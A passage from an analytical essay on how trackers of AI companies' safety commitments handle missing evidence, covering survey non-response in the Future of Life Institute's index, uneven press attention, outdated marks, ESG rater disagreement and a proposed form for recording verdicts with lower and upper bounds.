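| Z.ai | 1.12 | Yes | 0.88 | Yes | −0.24 |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.98 | No | 0.87 | No | −0.11 |
| xAI | 1.17 | Yes | 0.65 | No | −0.52 |
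| DeepSeek | 1.02 | No | 0.47 | No | −0.55 |
| Mistral | – | – | 0.33 | No | – |

If answering had nothing to do with the scores, the chance of such a perfect split in 2026 would be 1 in 126, so it is unlikely to be a coincidence. But the split depends on small margins. Z.ai is ahead of Alibaba Cloud by 0.01, and in the winter it was ahead of Meta by 0.02.

Answering the survey is one of the ten indicators for information sharing. If a reviewer weighted the ten equally, answering could add up to 0.07 points to the overall score (4.3 ÷ 10 ÷ 6). Z.ai may therefore rank above Alibaba Cloud only because it answered FLI's survey.

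Between the two editions, Meta began answering the survey and rose from sixth to fourth, while xAI stopped answering and fell from fourth to seventh. The six companies that didn't change whether they answered lost 0.17 points on average, with individual losses between 0.01 and 0.55. DeepSeek, which answered neither time, lost slightly more than xAI, so xAI's fall isn't unusual enough to attribute to its not answering. Meta's rise is more notable, since no other company's score went up.

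The domain grades give some support to the idea that silence hurt xAI. Its grades fell most in information sharing, from C to D, and governance, from D to F. But FLI rated xAI's whistleblowing policy, which counts under governance, using the company's answers to the previous survey, so its silence removed less evidence than it might seem.

Much else changed between the two editions, including the list of indicators and the review panel. Reviewers also considered evidence that did not require a survey response. They credited Meta for publishing a more detailed safety framework and doing more testing, and criticised xAI over reports that its Grok chatbot had produced sexual images of children on a large scale.

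A company that doesn't answer a survey may still have better practices than those that do. In summer 2025, only OpenAI, xAI and Zhipu (now Z.ai) answered the Future of Life Institute's survey. Anthropic didn't answer and still came first, while Zhipu answered and got a failing grade. These results weaken the argument that silence suggests bad news because companies with good news should want to share it if answering takes little effort. A company may ignore a survey because its lawyers advise it to, because it distrusts the organisation behind it, or because nobody has time, and Anthropic evidently had some such reason.

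Trackers can still treat a company's silence as evidence of its conduct. The Future of Life Institute writes that there is "no evidence of a meaningful safety team" at xAI, which may be because xAI has no such team or because it didn't tell anyone about it. The Institute also acknowledges that its governance grades for the weaker companies depended largely on missing evidence, and that it has difficulty telling poor transparency from poor practice.

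The survey probably explains little of the gap between 1.83 and 0.58. Four of the five companies that answered it have published safety frameworks, compared with one of the four that didn't, and reviewers could read those frameworks without the survey. The survey matters more for close calls such as Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud. FLI could measure its effect by having each reviewer grade the companies before and after seeing the survey answers. If the grades barely changed, readers wouldn't need to worry about which companies had answered.

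### Press attention

The Future of Life Institute says investigative journalism was an important part of its evidence because it revealed practices that companies hadn't disclosed. But journalists mostly look for wrongdoing, and they concentrate on a few well-known companies.

Suppose company B is famous, and reporters uncover six of its nine hidden breaches. The log grows from 1 entry to 7. The share kept among promises outsiders can check falls from 80% to 36%, and the upper bound falls from 95% to 65%. The rubric score and the lower bound stay at 20%. B's conduct hasn't changed, and an obscure company with the same record would still have one entry in the log and an upper bound of 95%.

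Uneven press attention distorts the upper bound as well as the log. Each company's bounds are still correct, but readers shouldn't treat a difference between two companies' upper bounds, or between the midpoints of their ranges, as a difference in conduct. A famous company may have a lower upper bound only because reporters have ruled out the more flattering possibilities.

Reviewers' attention can concentrate on one company, as it did with military use. Several companies dropped their bans on it, but according to the Future of Life Institute, the reviewers explicitly weighed the subject only for Anthropic, whose work for the Pentagon and reported link to a strike on a school had attracted criticism. Anthropic still got the best grade in that domain, a B-, so the effect on its score may have been small. But someone reading the reviewers' comments could easily conclude that military work was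 mainly an issue at Anthropic.

Wang and colleagues avoided this problem by excluding all press reports. As a result, a company can't lose a point for a breach that a journalist has documented, however solid the evidence.

A better solution is to include press reports but label them, so that readers can recalculate a score without them. The tracker's staff should also run the same searches for every company, in the languages its local press uses, and record how many relevant reports they find. Finding no breaches in 400 articles is much stronger evidence than finding none in 3.

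### Old marks

An old mark is a kind of missing evidence that is easy to overlook, because the tracker still counts it. Suppose a tracker's staff last checked 10 of company A's 20 promises more than a year ago and found 8 kept and 2 broken. They checked the other 10 more recently, with the same result. The tracker shows a score of 80%, but if the staff treat the old marks as unknown, A's score could be anywhere between 40% and 90%.

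Old marks don't consistently favour open or secretive companies, and only marks for ongoing conduct need to expire. If a company promised to publish a framework by February 2025 and didn't, a mark for missing that deadline will still be correct in ten years.

Logs have a related problem, because a company followed for longer has more time to accumulate entries. A company that a tracker has followed for three years may have four entries, and one that it has followed for six months may have two. The second company has the shorter list but three times as many recorded breaches per year. A log's makers should therefore state when they began following each company. Comparisons between two companies are safest over a period when the log covered both.

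### Does more disclosure make raters agree?

Research on ESG ratings suggests that different trackers may agree less with each other as companies publish more. These ratings score companies on environmental, social and governance matters, mainly for investors, and the agencies that produce them often disagree about the same company.

In *Why is Corporate Virtue in the Eye of The Beholder?*, Christensen, Serafeim and Sikochi (2019) found that raters disagreed more about companies that disclosed more, contrary to the usual view that more information reduces disagreement.

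A simple comparison of companies would be weak evidence, because large or controversial companies may both disclose more and divide opinion. The published version, *Why is Corporate Virtue in the Eye of The Beholder?* (*The Accounting Review*, 2022), therefore controls for lasting differences between companies, such as size. It also compares how disagreement changed for companies that were forced by rules to disclose more and for companies the rules didn't affect. The result held both times, which makes it more likely that disclosure itself causes some of the disagreement.

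This is consistent with the formula for the bounds. More disclosure narrows the range of what might be true, provided everyone applies the same test to the same promises. But it also gives raters more to interpret, and they may choose different tests or weigh the same facts differently. Two raters who both penalise silence will agree on a zero for a company that publishes nothing, but if it publishes a 100-page report, one may be impressed by the testing and the other alarmed by the results.

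Something similar may happen with AI companies. Wang and colleagues attributed disagreements between the two scorers in the White House study mainly to vague promises and to differences in how much detail companies' documents contained. They could test whether the ESG result holds in their own data by calculating how often the scorers initially agreed about each company. If it does, the scorers should have agreed more often about Apple, which had little public evidence, than about OpenAI. FLI could do the same with its reviewers' grades and publish the spread for each company without revealing who gave which grade.

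The effect may be weaker in AI trackers. ESG agencies cover many subjects and use their own methods, whereas a tracker with yes-or-no tests leaves less room for interpretation. Most companies in the ESG research also have nothing to do with AI. But the finding, like the trackers' shared evidence, is a reason not to treat agreement between them as a sign of accuracy. They may agree about Mistral because they have so little information to interpret.

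Disagreement among raters is also no reason for companies to disclose less. Readers can use a published document to decide for themselves which rater is right, but they have nothing to check when a company has published nothing, even if the raters agree.

Serafeim writes in *ESG: Hyperboles and Reality* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance) that ESG measurement has mostly covered companies' activities, not the outcomes. A tracker that counts safety frameworks and red-teaming exercises also measures activities. A company can have both and still release a dangerous model, so the tracker's makers should be clear that they are judging only whether the company did what it promised.

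### A form for a defensible verdict

A tracker can avoid most of these distortions by recording the same six things for every verdict:

1. **The promise.** Quote the wording and name the text and version. The dispute over DeepSeek's supposed absence from a second round of commitments arose partly because the two sides seem to have meant different texts.
2. **The date.** Give the day the company made the promise, any deadline, and the last day for which there is evidence about its conduct.
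3. **The evidence.** List the documents, tests, press reports and replies from the company, and state where the staff searched without success.
4. **The mark.** Choose kept, broken or not observable. If the promise doesn't apply to the company, leave it out of the total.
5. **The bounds.** When several promises make up a score, give the lowest and highest values it could take.
6. **What would change the mark.** Name the document, test or answer that would settle the question, so that the company or a reader can supply it.

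The entries below apply the form to two sets of marks from the White House study. The original rubric gives every missing point the same score of zero.

| | Meta: protecting model weights | OpenAI: public reporting |
|---|---|---|
| Promise | Keep unreleased weights in a secure environment, limit access to staff who need it, and run a programme to detect insider threats | Report each model's capabilities, limitations, appropriate and inappropriate uses, safety tests, societal risks and adversarial tests |
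| Date | Made in July 2023, evidence to 31 December 2024 | Made in July 2023, evidence to 31 December 2024 |
| Evidence | Meta's own publications, with no adequate proof found for any of the three parts | Report on the o1 model and usage policies, with no full account of its limitations and no list of appropriate uses |
| Mark | Not observable (3) | Kept (5), broken on the researchers' reading (2) |
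| Bounds | 0% to 100% | 71% |
| What would change it | A statement from Meta on each part, an outside audit, or proof that weights were stolen because a protection was missing | An overlooked document from before the cutoff, or a good argument that the safety problems described in the o1 report count as limitations |

The entry for Meta shows readers that nobody outside the company can judge the promise, and shows Meta what to publish. The entry for OpenAI is a firm verdict that OpenAI can challenge on specific grounds. Both entries describe the situation at the end of 2024, so a tracker would need to recheck them before using them today.

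The usual objection to bounds is that they are too wide to be useful. Manski recounts that the statistician William Cochran helped propose a similarly cautious treatment of missing survey answers in 1954 but later played it down because the possible errors were so large. A secretive company might also quote only the upper bound and advertise that it had kept "up to 95%" of its promises.

Trackers can make these misjudgements less likely by printing the counts before the percentages. "Company B: 4 kept, 1 broken, 15 not observable" is easy to understand, and readers will notice the 15. A separate, clearly labelled score for disclosure would let the tracker penalise a company for secrecy without claiming to know what it is hiding.

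A tracker should rank one company above another only if the first company's lowest possible score is higher than the second's highest. For the invented companies, the verdict would read: "A kept 80% of its promises and B kept between 20% and 95%, so we can't rank them on the present evidence. Four more confirmed breaches by B would put A ahead."
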